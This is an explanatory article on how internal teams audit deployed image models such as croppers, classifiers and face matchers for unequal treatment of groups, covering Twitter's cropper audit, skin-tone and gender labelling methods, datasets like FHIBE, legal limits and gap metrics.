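# Bias audits of deployed image models: how internal teams use labelled datasets to find the source of unequal treatment

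## What an internal bias audit of an image model is

An internal bias audit of an image model is a test that a company's own staff run to find out whether the model treats groups of people differently and, if so, why. An image model is a program, built from training examples, that takes in a picture or a text prompt and returns a score, a label or a new picture. Platforms use these models to crop and tag photos, match faces, check ages and remove nudity. The audit covers a deployed model, meaning one that already runs in a product, and the rules that turn its scores into what users see. Auditors mainly use a labelled dataset, which is a set of test images labelled with attributes of the people in them, such as skin tone, gender or age, and with the correct answer where one exists.

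An audit often starts with a complaint. In September 2020, for instance, Twitter users posted photos in which the site's automatic crop had kept a light-skinned person and cut out a dark-skinned one. A team that receives examples like these has to determine whether the cause is chance, the choice of pictures, or the model itself.

An image cropper that is equally likely to pick a light-skinned or a dark-skinned face can still look biased by chance in a small test. If a user tries it on five photos that each show one light-skinned and one dark-skinned face, the chance that it picks the light-skinned face every time is 1 in 32. If a thousand users try this, about thirty will get that result, and they are the ones most likely to post about it.

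The choice of pictures is harder to rule out. The light-skinned person in a posted photo may also be in better light or closer to the camera, and either could explain the crop. Auditors call such a factor a confounder, meaning something that varies with the attribute under test and could produce the gap by itself. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), the paper from the company's own audit, credits a Twitter user with observing that one example cannot establish a systematic difference. Twitter similarly explains in a blog post, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), that it ran its test on a larger dataset to find out whether the model was at fault.

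Users' examples still help a team decide where to look. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), a study of how ordinary users uncover bias, describes a researcher who came across a bias in everyday use and then ran a formal audit to get firmer evidence.

### The models and the parts around them

Image models on platforms come in roughly six kinds.

| Kind of model | What it returns | Usual rule | What the user sees |
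|---|---|---|---|
| Cropper | A score for each region of a picture | Crop around the highest score | A preview |
| Classifier | A score for each label, such as "smiling" or "under 18" | Apply the label above a set score | A tag, a caption or an age check |
| Face matcher | A similarity score for two faces | Declare a match above a set score | Access to an account, or a list of candidates |
| Quality scorer | A number for sharpness, lighting or appeal | Reject low scores, or sort by score | A refused ID photo, or a lower place in a list |
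| Content filter | A score for nudity, violence and the like | Hide or remove above a set score | A blurred or missing picture |
| Generator | A new picture | Block some prompts and some results | The picture, or a refusal |

These categories overlap. A nudity filter is a classifier, but it has its own row because its mistakes take down people's pictures. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found four such filters in the code that X, formerly Twitter, has released. If X switches them on, they remove posts that the company's language model Grok has flagged as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Age classifiers are also spreading. PBS reports that the gaming site Roblox requires players who want to chat to submit a video selfie, which software uses to estimate their age. Some experts doubt such estimates for women and certain racial groups, PBS adds. According to the trade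 site PPC Land, Meta added a visual analysis of height and bone structure on Instagram and Facebook in some markets in May 2026.

In every kind of image model, a picture passes through the same stages: input, preprocessing, model score, decision rule and display. In Twitter's cropper, as Yee and colleagues describe it, the input was a photo that did not fit the shape of the preview. The software laid a grid of points over the photo, and a saliency model, which predicts which parts of an image people will look at first, scored every point. Its builders had trained it on recordings of where people looked. The decision rule was an argmax, which always picks the highest-scoring option, however small its lead. Cropping code then trimmed the width or height to keep the winning point in the frame, and repeated this for each preview shape. But if the scores on the left and right halves nearly mirrored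 each other, the code ignored the winning point and cropped to the centre. A bias in the crop shown in the timeline could have entered at any of these stages.

### Errors, preferences and depictions

"Unequal treatment" covers at least three different things, and they call for different tests.

A model can make more mistakes for one group than for another. Counting mistakes requires a correct answer, as in face matching, where two photos either show the same person or do not. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), a British measurement institute, tested the face matcher that UK police use to search the Police National Database. An internal team would make the same measurement, although this was an external test commissioned by the Home Office. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, quotes the software's false match rates at a lower setting: 0.04 percent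 for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4 percent for men and 9.9 percent for women. A single rate for Black people would have hidden that nearly all of their false matches involved women, which is why auditors report results by subgroup, meaning the people who share one attribute or a combination of them.

In other cases, there is no correct answer. Yee and colleagues point out that no crop is ideal when a preview has room for only one of two people. An error rate is then meaningless, so the team instead checks whether members of each group stay in the picture equally often, a condition called demographic parity. A cropper that kept the woman in 60 out of 100 photos of a woman beside a man would not meet this condition, even though no single crop was a mistake.

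Another kind of unequal treatment is representational harm, which comes from how a group is depicted or left out rather than from the loss of a good or service. Google Photos, for example, once tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas". Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, observe that neither the tag nor the picture would have been objectionable alone. In an accuracy count, this would be one wrong tag, with the same weight as a sofa tagged as a chair. Representational harm can also occur without an error. Some taggers tend to describe men by their professions and women by their appearance, and every one of those tags may be accurate. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) covers five forms of this harm: denying people the chance to identify themselves, presenting the link between looks and group as natural,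 stereotyping, erasing and demeaning.

One incident can belong under several of these headings. For example, a tagger that labels female doctors "nurse" both makes an error and repeats a stereotype. Katzman and colleagues warn that nobody can tell from the choice of metric which harm its user had in mind, so it helps if a team writes down the harm it means to measure before it starts counting.

### From complaint to retest

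An audit can start from a user complaint or from a risk the team has identified itself. Suppose users complain that an image-cropping model cuts out dark-skinned people. This is too vague to test, so the team turns it into a measurable hypothesis that when a photo shows one light-skinned and one dark-skinned person, the model crops to the light-skinned person more than half the time. To test this, the team needs a dataset of many people whose skin tone is recorded, and it pairs them at random so that no one chooses who appears with whom. The team then runs the deployed model on the pairs, counts the outcomes, and reports the count for each subgroup with a margin of error.

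If the gap is larger than chance would produce, the team looks for its cause, which is the hardest part of an audit. The usual method is to change one thing and measure again. Katzman and colleagues give the example of partly covered faces. If a gap between groups shrinks when testers remove those pictures, the covering probably caused it. Finding the cause does not settle whether the gap is acceptable, since people with covered faces still get worse service.

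The fix depends on the cause, so more varied training data will not repair a fault in the cropping rule. After the fix, the team retests the new version, preferably on pictures that were not used to make it. This retest is needed even if an earlier test found no bias. *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (Twitter, 2020) reports that the company tested its cropper before launch and found no bias. After complaints, Twitter promised a more rigorous analysis.

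Finding bias does not by itself lead to a fix. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use a face matcher known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. According to a second report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office has since bought a different algorithm that it says showed "no statistically significant" bias. That result is weak evidence if the test contained few faces, because a small test can miss real bias.

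### The framework of Raji and colleagues

Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, gave the first full description of the internal audit in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where auditors have long worked from a trail of documents. Their framework, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. One of their two worked examples is an invented company whose photo booths take a picture when a model detects a smile.

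In Scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for, whom it could affect and which of the company's declared principles apply. The product team supplies its requirements document, and the auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They do little work on the system itself at this stage.

During mapping, the auditors record who built what, interview the engineers, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method that lists the ways a design could foreseeably fail. For the photo booth, one such failure is that the product would exclude people with autism and people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

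In Artifact Collection, the auditors gather documents, mainly the model card and the datasheet. The model card states how the developers built a model, what they meant it for and how it performs for different groups. The datasheet gives similar information about a dataset. If these are missing, the auditors can make the product team write them after the fact. The smile detector's training set, a collection of celebrity photos, is fairly balanced between women and men, but only 22.1 percent of the faces belong to people over 46.

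In Testing, the auditors feed the system inputs chosen to make it fail and rank each failure by likelihood and severity. The smile detector does worse for under-represented groups. In Reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage and draw up a plan with the engineers. The booth company might retrain on more varied faces and ship with the smile trigger off until a customer opts in. All the documents go into a design history file, which the auditors use to write their report.

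Raji and colleagues call the process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they consider this a strength. Their framework is less complete for a team investigating a complaint, because they designed it mainly for products that have not launched, and none of its five stages is devoted to finding the cause of a disparity. They also leave it to future standards to decide how close to parity a classifier must come. They concede that internal auditors share an interest with the employer they audit, which is a reason to have outside checks as well.

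Nothing has replaced SMACTR outright, but later work has extended or supplemented it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) incorporates it into a procedure for outside assessors. It also names official guidance that companies now have for internal governance, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues for internal audit at the developers of the most advanced models, as a way to meet their commitments under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. All of this concerns general governance, so an image team will still have to design its own experiments.

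Company practice has also changed, though unevenly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In the early studies, many participants had never tested for fairness, and those who had were mostly reacting to a public incident or following one colleague's initiative. In studies published after 2023, many described established in-house procedures. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, so it records what practitioners say they do. By contrast, in the smaller study *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), 16 of the 26 practitioners reported that fairness played no part in decisions, and 11 reported that ordinary performance metrics were used in its place. Overall accuracy is an average across everyone, so it can't show a gap between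 groups.

### What insiders can reach

Anyone with an account can upload pictures to an image model and see what it returns. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access. They distinguish it from white-box access, which opens up the model's inner workings, and from "outside-the-box" access to such things as training data, code and internal test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited and lets the auditor query that system as often as needed. It may be enough to show that a gap in treatment exists.

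A model's outputs alone are usually not enough to find the cause of unequal treatment. Suppose a cropper scores one face 0.80 and another 0.81. An outsider sees the crop land on the second face, as it would have if the first had scored 0.10. Only someone with the raw scores can tell that they were almost equal and that the argmax rule picked the slightly higher one. Casper and colleagues make the general point that a tester who has only outputs cannot study one component, such as a filter, apart from the others.

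Insiders can check whether the training data included enough faces of the kind the model handles badly. They can test older versions of the model to find out when a gap appeared and whether an earlier repair worked. They can also use logs to measure how often real users upload the kind of picture that triggers the problem, which is information no test set contains.

Even when a company publishes its code, outsiders can't see everything an internal team can. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's recommendation system through about 615,000 lines of released code and found 13 places where the running code depends on a model, list or setting missing from the release. All 30 weights that rank posts are set to zero in the public version because X sets the real values elsewhere, and the release doesn't define what Grok counts as "spam" or "low quality". EU law now lets vetted researchers request non-public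 data from the largest platforms, and these requests may eventually include code.

Insiders can also change the product by replacing the decision rule without changing the model, retraining the model, or switching the feature off, and then measure again. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that companies rarely share the results of internal audits. Twitter's cropper is a rare case in which outsiders can follow the work from complaint to product change, because the company published its paper and code.

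## How test images are labelled by skin tone, gender and other attributes

To compare how the cropper treated Black and white people, Twitter's auditors needed to know who belonged to which group. They used labels that editors had already recorded in Wikidata, a public database of facts about notable people. Other teams ask the people in the pictures, pay annotators to label them, or use another model to predict the labels. These methods measure different things, so two teams can test the same model on the same pictures and report different gaps between groups.

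### Where labels come from

When people describe themselves, the label records their identity, or the closest option on the form. This is the best source for anything a photo can't show, such as ancestry. But self-reports are expensive to collect, and teams usually can't check them. People also describe visible traits imprecisely. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, asked more than 1,700 volunteers to pick the colour swatch closest to their own skin. They had measured the volunteers' skin with a colorimeter, a handheld sensor that lights a small patch and reads its colour. The colour difference between the chosen swatch and the measured skin was generally larger than the difference between two readings from opposite sides of the same person. Some of that error comes from the scales, which may not contain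 the right colour.

Annotators record how a person looks to a stranger, while self-reports record how people identify themselves. According to Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, self-reports suit a team that wants to know how a model serves people with a given identity, while annotations suit one that wants to know how it handles people of a given appearance. Generated pictures show nobody who could be asked, so teams can only label appearance. The weakness of annotation is that the label depends on the annotator and the lighting.

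Labels taken from public records are what an editor or official wrote down. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, used a US government collection of mugshots in which a third party, not the person arrested, had assigned each person's race. A team that relies on such records often can't find out who assigned a label or what rule they followed. The people in these records are also unusual. Wikidata, for example, covers notable people, whose photos are often professional and well lit, so a model may do better on those photos than on users' snapshots.

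A model that labels images mostly imitates human annotators, because it learned from images they labelled. Labelling this way is cheap, but the errors can be large. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to sort faces into ten skin tones. When tested on people it had not seen, it chose the same tone as the human label 43 percent of the time and came within one tone 87 percent of the time. On FACET, a dataset from Meta, those figures fell to 27 and 70 percent. Random guessing would score 10 and 28 percent, and one earlier tool did worse than random guessing on FACET.

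Published accuracy figures for labelling models can be very misleading. When Matias and colleagues put photos of the same person in both the training and the test set, their model scored about 90 percent. The same version scored about 36 percent on people who weren't in the training set, which suggests that it had largely learned to recognise individuals. A labelling model may also need to detect a face before labelling it. Schumann and colleagues warn that if the face detector misses more people in one group, those people drop out of the audit without anyone noticing.

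### Race, ancestry and gender

"Race" can mean several things. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) distinguish the race a person selects on a form, the race they identify as, the race they believe others see, the race others do see, and physical traits such as skin colour. They tested emotion classifiers on FairFace, a set of faces that annotators had sorted into seven racial groups, so they report results by "observed race". Their findings may not hold if the same people are grouped by the race they select themselves.

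Ancestry refers to where a person's forebears came from. Howard and colleagues point out that racial categories differ between countries and change over time. A dataset with people from many countries therefore needs a more stable label. For Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a test set of photos released in November 2025, people chose from five world regions and, if they wished, 22 subregions. They could pick more than one.

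Skin tone is a physical trait that varies widely among people of the same race or ancestry. Khan and Stinson use it as a stand-in for race but call it imperfect. It can't replace ancestry in an audit, since the FHIBE paper reports larger gaps between subgroups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between subgroups defined by only one of them.

Gender raises a similar problem. Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender, and perceived gender is what an observer infers from hair, clothes and face. The two usually match, but observers and models tend to misgender people who don't look typical of their gender. For example, CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, often misgendered people in FHIBE who use "he" and have long hair.

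FHIBE records pronouns instead of gender identity because people are more likely to share their pronouns publicly, while gender identity can be quite sensitive, particularly for minorities (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). A cropping model has only pixels as input, so perceived gender is closer to what it responds to, but self-reported gender is more relevant to measuring who gets cropped out. A team that can collect both labels should therefore keep both.

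### Skin tone scales

The Fitzpatrick scale was the first to become common in audits. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced it in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disorders. It sorted people with white skin into four types by how they burn and tan. Type I, the lightest, always burns and never tans. A revision in 1988 added types V and VI for darker skin, and type VI never burns. Doctors assign a type by questioning patients or examining them in person.

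The Fitzpatrick scale assigns people to one of six skin types using questions about how their skin reacts to the sun. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used the six types to sort photos for *Gender Shades*, their audit of commercial gender classifiers, and many later studies followed them. Annotators can't tell from a photo how someone's skin reacts to the sun, so they judge its colour instead. Howard and colleagues argue that changing the questions produces a different scale, even if the name stays the same.

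One study tested whether the Fitzpatrick scale's original medical questionnaire measures skin tone by comparing volunteers' answers with colorimeter readings of their faces. Measured lightness changed relatively little from one Fitzpatrick type to the next, and the types tracked self-reported race more closely than they tracked lightness. An audit that reports results by Fitzpatrick type may therefore be grouping people by something closer to race than to skin tone.

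The Monk scale has ten tones and is based only on appearance. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed it to cover a wider range of skin than Fitzpatrick's types, with few enough shades that annotators can tell them apart, which can be hard with an older 36-shade chart. Annotators match a person to a colour sample, shown as a flat swatch or a shaded sphere. Cook and colleagues note that nobody has published how Monk arrived at the ten colours. They built a rival ten-step scale with evenly spaced lightness from 2,517 colorimeter readings, and report that people used it more accurately and consistently than the Monk scale. A test by another group would carry more weight, because they were evaluating their own scale.

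Auditors can also skip the human and calculate a value from the pixels. The usual starting point is CIELAB, a way of writing colours that follows human vision. It gives each colour a lightness L\*, from 0 for black to 100 for white, a value a\* that runs from green to red, and a value b\* that runs from blue to yellow. The individual typology angle (ITA) combines two of them:

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

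A higher angle means lighter skin, and a common cut-off between light and dark is 28 degrees. For a face with an L\* of 65 and a b\* of 15, the fraction is 15/15, or 1, and the angle is 45 degrees, so the face counts as light. If a dimmer photo of the same face lowers L\* to 55 and leaves b\* unchanged, the fraction is 5/15 and the angle is about 18 degrees, so the face counts as dark.

Another flaw of ITA is that it leaves out a\*, the red-green value. The scientists who proposed the angle in 1991 developed it for white people's skin, and they acknowledged that other populations would need a\* as well. Cook and colleagues add that the fixed value of 50 has no theoretical support.

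### What a light-to-dark scale misses

Thong, Joniak and Xiang, in *Beyond Skin Tone*, propose using two numbers. They take L\* as the measure of skin tone and add a hue angle, which runs from red to yellow:

h\* = arctan(b\* / a\*) × 180/π

One method classes skin as light when L\*, a measure of lightness, is above 60, and as yellow rather than red when the hue angle is above 55 degrees. Two people with the same skin tone can therefore fall into different groups if their hues differ. In CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photos, 47 percent of the faces were light and red, and 6 percent were dark and yellow.

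Thong and colleagues tried the measure on Twitter's cropper. They took 739 portraits of Asian, Black, Indian, Latino and white people, shot under controlled conditions, and made 22,500 test images that each showed two faces, one above the other. They spread the pairs evenly over the combinations of gender and ethnicity. The cropper picked one face from each pair, and the researchers scored the results with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A face gains points when the cropper picks it, and gains more if the other face had a higher rating. With ratings R₁ and R₂, the chance that the cropper picks the first face is

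p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

The average ratings implied that the cropper would pick a light face over a dark one 60.7 percent of the time, and a red face over a yellow one 58.3 percent of the time. Both differences were statistically significant. Light, red faces did best, and dark, yellow faces did worst. Light, yellow faces and dark, red faces did about equally well. A scale that measured only lightness would put the light, yellow faces in the favoured group and hide their disadvantage.

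The result shows that an auditor's choice of groups can hide a gap nearly as large as the one the auditor was looking for. It doesn't prove that the cropper reacts to hue itself, because hue varies between ethnic groups along with other facial features, any of which could explain the result.

The evidence on face matchers is weaker. Thong and colleagues tested three public models on 1,000 pairs of photos. All three were more accurate for lighter skin than for darker skin, and for redder skin than for yellower skin, by about one percentage point or less. FaceNet had a bigger gap by hue (94.9 against 93.8 percent) than by tone (94.6 against 94.0). ArcFace scored 92.6 percent on dark, red faces and 96.8 percent on dark, yellow ones, the reverse of the overall pattern for hue. With 1,000 pairs split into four groups, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

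### How far annotators agree

Annotators often disagree on the exact skin tone, but they are usually close. Matias and colleagues had three people label the same 1,000 individuals on the Monk scale. On average, two annotators chose the same tone 38.8 percent of the time and came within one tone of each other 88 percent of the time.

The effect of disagreements over a person's skin tone depends on how the team groups the tones. If it calls tones 1 to 5 light and 6 to 10 dark, a disagreement between neighbouring tones changes the person's group only when those tones are 5 and 6. An audit that compares only the two ends of the scale avoids most of this problem but has no results for people in the middle.

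Schumann and colleagues ran a larger test at Google. They photographed 19 people, who covered the whole Monk scale, in good and poor lighting, and collected 25 labels per image, five each from annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines. The median label was within one tone of Monk's own label for 18 of the 19 people, and the average difference was 0.78 tones in both good and poor lighting. Annotators within a region agreed strongly with one another, though somewhat less on poorly lit photos.

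However, the labels differed systematically between regions. In a smaller test with professional photographers, those in India tended to place the same person between tones 3 and 5, while those in the United States chose 5 to 7. A team that hires all its annotators in one country could therefore get labels that agree well with each other but are all shifted in the same direction. If the lighting is poor or unknown, Schumann and colleagues recommend ten annotators per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

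*Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) suggests that annotators may agree less when labelling patches of skin without a face, because they have less context.

### How lighting changes the reading

Matias and colleagues warn that a person with the darkest Monk tone, 10, can look like a 3 under intense light. Howard and colleagues studied photos of 345 people from nine cameras, along with older photos and colorimeter readings of the same people. Skin lightness calculated from different photos of one person varied widely compared with the colorimeter reading. Only tighter control of the camera, background and surroundings reduced the variation, and a platform has no such control over the photos its users upload.

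People can partly correct for lighting when they judge skin tone, because they see the rest of the scene. Schumann and colleagues' results suggest this, and Cook and colleagues found that annotators compensated for some of the colour differences between cameras. But Cook and colleagues also found biases related to race in the same ratings. Earlier experiments had shown that people judge the lightness of a grey face partly by its perceived race. Compared with pixel values, human labels therefore depend less on lighting and more on what the annotator believes about the person.

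Researchers disagree about which kind of skin-tone label to use. Thong and colleagues prefer to label skin colour as it appears in the photo, because that is the model's input, and they favour calculating it to avoid annotators' subjectivity. Howard and colleagues argue that values taken from uncontrolled photos do not properly measure skin tone.

Each position makes sense for a different question. Apparent colour helps explain what the model reacts to. But a complaint about unequal treatment concerns people, and a light-skinned person photographed in a dark room is still light-skinned. To investigate such a complaint, the team needs a skin tone label that stays the same across photos of the same person, and a separate label for the lighting.

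### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

Random labelling errors make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a model fails on 20 percent of dark-skinned people and 10 percent of light-skinned people, a true gap of 10 points. The test set has 1,000 people in each group, and 10 percent of each group are labelled as the other. The measured failure rates would then be about 19 percent and 11 percent, a gap of 8 points.

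| Label | Who is in the group | Failures | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 900 dark-skinned, 100 light-skinned | 180 + 10 = 190 | 19% |
| Light | 900 light-skinned, 100 dark-skinned | 90 + 20 = 110 | 11% |

Wrong group labels make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. For two groups of equal size with the same share *e* of wrong labels, the measured gap is the true gap times (1 − 2*e*). If 25 percent of the labels are wrong, the measured gap is half the true gap, so a measured gap of 8 points means a true gap of 16 points.

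Labelling errors shrink the measured gap in failure rates more when the groups differ in size. Suppose a model fails on 20 percent of dark-skinned people and 10 percent of light-skinned people. If a test set has 100 dark-skinned and 900 light-skinned people, and 10 percent of each group is mislabelled, the group labelled dark contains 90 dark-skinned and 90 light-skinned people. Its failure rate is 15 percent, compared with 10.1 percent for the group labelled light, so the measured gap is about 5 points instead of 10. This is common because many face datasets contain few dark-skinned people.

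Skin-tone labelling errors that are not random can create a gap in failure rates where none exists. For example, a model might fail on 5 percent of well-lit photos and 25 percent of dim ones, whatever the person's skin tone. If the test set has 100 photos of light-skinned people and 100 of dark-skinned people, and 20 in each group are dim, the true failure rate is 9 percent for both. But if annotators label every light-skinned person in a dim photo as dark, the group labelled light has only the 80 well-lit photos and a failure rate of 5 percent. The group labelled dark has 80 well-lit and 40 dim photos and a failure rate of 11.7 percent. The audit would report a gap of almost 7 points, all of it due to lighting.

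Inaccurate labels can also lead a team to blame the wrong attribute. Howard and colleagues simulated a face recognition system whose performance depended on skin lightness and not on race. When they added noise to the lightness values, the statistical analysis could wrongly select race as the explanation. Because race correlates with skin lightness, an accurate race label can predict failures better than a noisy lightness label. A team that finds a racial gap "after controlling for skin tone" should check how accurate its skin tone measurements are.

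It also helps to have a second set of annotators relabel a random sample, including some badly lit photos. If the labels change more often in badly lit photos or for one demographic group, the errors are not random, and the team can't correct the gap just by dividing it by (1 − 2*e*).

### FHIBE

Sony built FHIBE with many of these problems in mind. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Companies that recruit online workers collected the photos for Sony, and people could send in pictures they had already taken. Each person in the photos signed a consent form designed to meet the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Participants may withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony then issues a new version without their photos and tells users by email to delete the old one, according to the dataset's official description, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark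 (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025).

Sony required pay of at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people in the photos was 12 times that. The images cost about $308,500. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost roughly $450,000 more, not counting the 25 staff who worked on the project. Xiang and colleagues report an average of $10.75 per image across all 28,703 images they collected. They rejected almost two thirds of these, many because of problems with quality or consent forms, so each published image cost about $30, excluding fixed costs.

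The people in the images reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry, hair, pose and skin tone. They also described the weather, the scene, the height of the camera and the direction of the light. The image files supplied the camera model and settings such as shutter speed, and annotators marked head pose and the outlines of bodies and faces. With these labels, a team can check whether a gap between groups is due to another difference, such as whether people were standing or lying down.

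The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* lists a "natural" skin tone, which describes the person, and an "apparent" skin tone, which describes how the person looks in the photo. A team needs both to separate the effect of dark skin from the effect of a dark photo. Both labels use the same six colours, which are named after the Fitzpatrick types even though participants chose a colour instead of answering questions about sunburn. The six colours are also coarser than the ten-tone Monk scale.

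FHIBE has other weaknesses. About 45 percent of the images come from Africa and only 4 percent from Europe, and older people and lighter skin tones are under-represented. Splitting the images by age, pronouns, ancestry subregion and skin tone gives 1,234 subgroups, half of which have nine images or fewer. Some participants also sent photos of other people. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspect images, then searched the web by hand for a sample of 400 of the remaining people and found 14 of them (3.5 percent). If any such photos are still in the dataset, their "self-reported" labels were made up by someone other than the person shown.

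### Casual Conversations and FACET

Meta has released the main alternatives, Casual Conversations and FACET. Casual Conversations is a pair of video collections made with the consent of paid or volunteer participants. FACET is a set of photos that annotators labelled without involving the people shown. The figures below come from Xiang and colleagues.

| | FHIBE | Casual Conversations v1 | Casual Conversations v2 | FACET |
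|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,318 images | 45,186 videos | 26,467 videos | About 32,000 images |
| People | 1,981 | 3,011 | 5,567 | About 50,000 |
| Origin | 81 countries and areas | Five US cities | Seven countries | Licensed photos, about half from Europe |
| Gender label | Own pronouns | Own report | Own report | Annotators |
| Skin tone label | Own report, six colours | Annotators, Fitzpatrick | Annotators, Fitzpatrick and Monk | Annotators, Monk |
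| Consent of people shown | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The choice of dataset depends on the model being tested. In the Casual Conversations videos, people face the camera, mostly indoors, with only their head and shoulders in view. These videos may be adequate for testing an age check based on a selfie, but they are a poor test of a cropper that has to handle whole scenes. FACET's pictures are the most varied of the four sets, and FHIBE's fall in between. Variety matters because an easy test set makes a model look good. For many tasks, the models that Xiang and colleagues tested did better on FHIBE than on pictures gathered from the web.

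### Legal limits

The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include data revealing racial or ethnic origin and biometric data used to identify someone. A company may use such data only under a specific exception, such as the person's explicit consent. Age, gender and skin tone are not on the list. Thong and colleagues observe that auditors use skin tone partly because race labels are often protected or missing. But a skin tone label attached to an identifiable person may still reveal ethnic origin, so using skin tone instead of race may not avoid the restriction.

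Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets providers of high-risk AI systems use special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must also limit and record access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Some face recognition systems count as high-risk, but an ordinary photo cropper does not, so the 2024 wording did not cover it.

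In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026. The proposal would have moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it, under conditions, to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Parliament and the member states then negotiated over the proposal. Neither the 2024 article nor the Commission's draft is a reliable guide to the current law, so a team would need to check the consolidated Act before relying on this permission for a cropper or a photo tagger.

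Other countries' rules limit who can appear in a test set. Sony did not accept participants living in mainland China, in countries under US sanctions, or in California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Hutiri and Hoag do not say why Sony left out the four states, but a likely reason is that Illinois, Texas and Washington have laws on biometric identifiers.

A dataset's licence also limits how teams can use it. FHIBE's terms forbid training models on it, except to detect or reduce bias, and forbid using it to predict a person's race or gender. They also forbid using it to test tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition. A team checking a police face matcher, where a wrong match can lead to an arrest, would need a different dataset.

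## Measuring a gap between groups

Once the dataset is labelled, a team can run the model on it and count the results for each group. The team counts mistakes if the task has a correct answer and selections if it doesn't.

### Selection rates

A selection rate is the share of a group's members that a model picks, keeps or approves:

selection rate = members of the group selected / members of the group tested

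A model meets demographic parity when it selects people from every group at the same rate. The measure suits croppers and rankers, which allocate limited space in a preview or near the top of a list, when there is no correct answer about who should get it. For example, when a cropper chooses between two people, neither crop is wrong, so auditors can't compare error rates and instead compare how often it keeps people from each group.

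The easiest way to test a cropper is with photos that each show one person from group A and one from group B. The team records *p*, the share of photos in which the cropper kept the person from group A. Parity means that *p* is 50 percent. The two selection rates are *p* and 1 − *p*, so the gap between them is 2*p* − 1. A cropper that keeps group A in 55 percent of photos has a gap of 10 points, but an auditor could also describe it as 5 points from parity. Anyone comparing two audits should check which figure each one gives.

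Parity can mislead when each image has a correct label. Suppose a team tests an age check on 100 women, 30 of them under 18, and 100 men, 10 of them under 18. A perfect classifier would block 30 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men, so it would fail parity despite making no mistakes.

### The two error rates of a face matcher

A face matcher does have correct answers, and it can go wrong in two ways:

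false positive rate = different-person pairs declared a match / all different-person pairs

false negative rate = same-person pairs declared different / all same-person pairs

Filters and age checks have the same two kinds of error. A nudity filter can remove a harmless picture or leave a nude one up.

How often a matcher confuses two strangers depends heavily on which pairs are tested. A matcher rarely confuses a young man with an old woman, so a test full of such pairs would make it look safer than it is. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide from the US standards institute that tests most commercial matchers, the two strangers in each pair should be of similar age, sex and ethnicity.

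Raising the threshold, the score above which the system declares a match, produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, so a team should report both rates at the threshold the product uses. At a threshold of 0.8, the face matcher that British police use on their national database had the large racial gaps in false positives described earlier, with a rate for Asian people a hundred times that for white people. At 0.9, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) records no false positives, but the software missed the right person in 13 percent of searches for Black people, 9 percent for white people and only 2 percent for Asian people.

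Which error matters more depends on the product.

| Product | What to compare between groups | Harm if the rate is high |
|---|---|---|
| Cropper | Selection rate | People disappear from previews |
| Ranking by photo quality | Selection rate for the top places | Fewer people see the picture |
| Face login | False negative rate, then false positive rate | The owner is locked out, or a stranger gets in |
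| Watchlist search | False positive rate | Staff stop an innocent passer-by |
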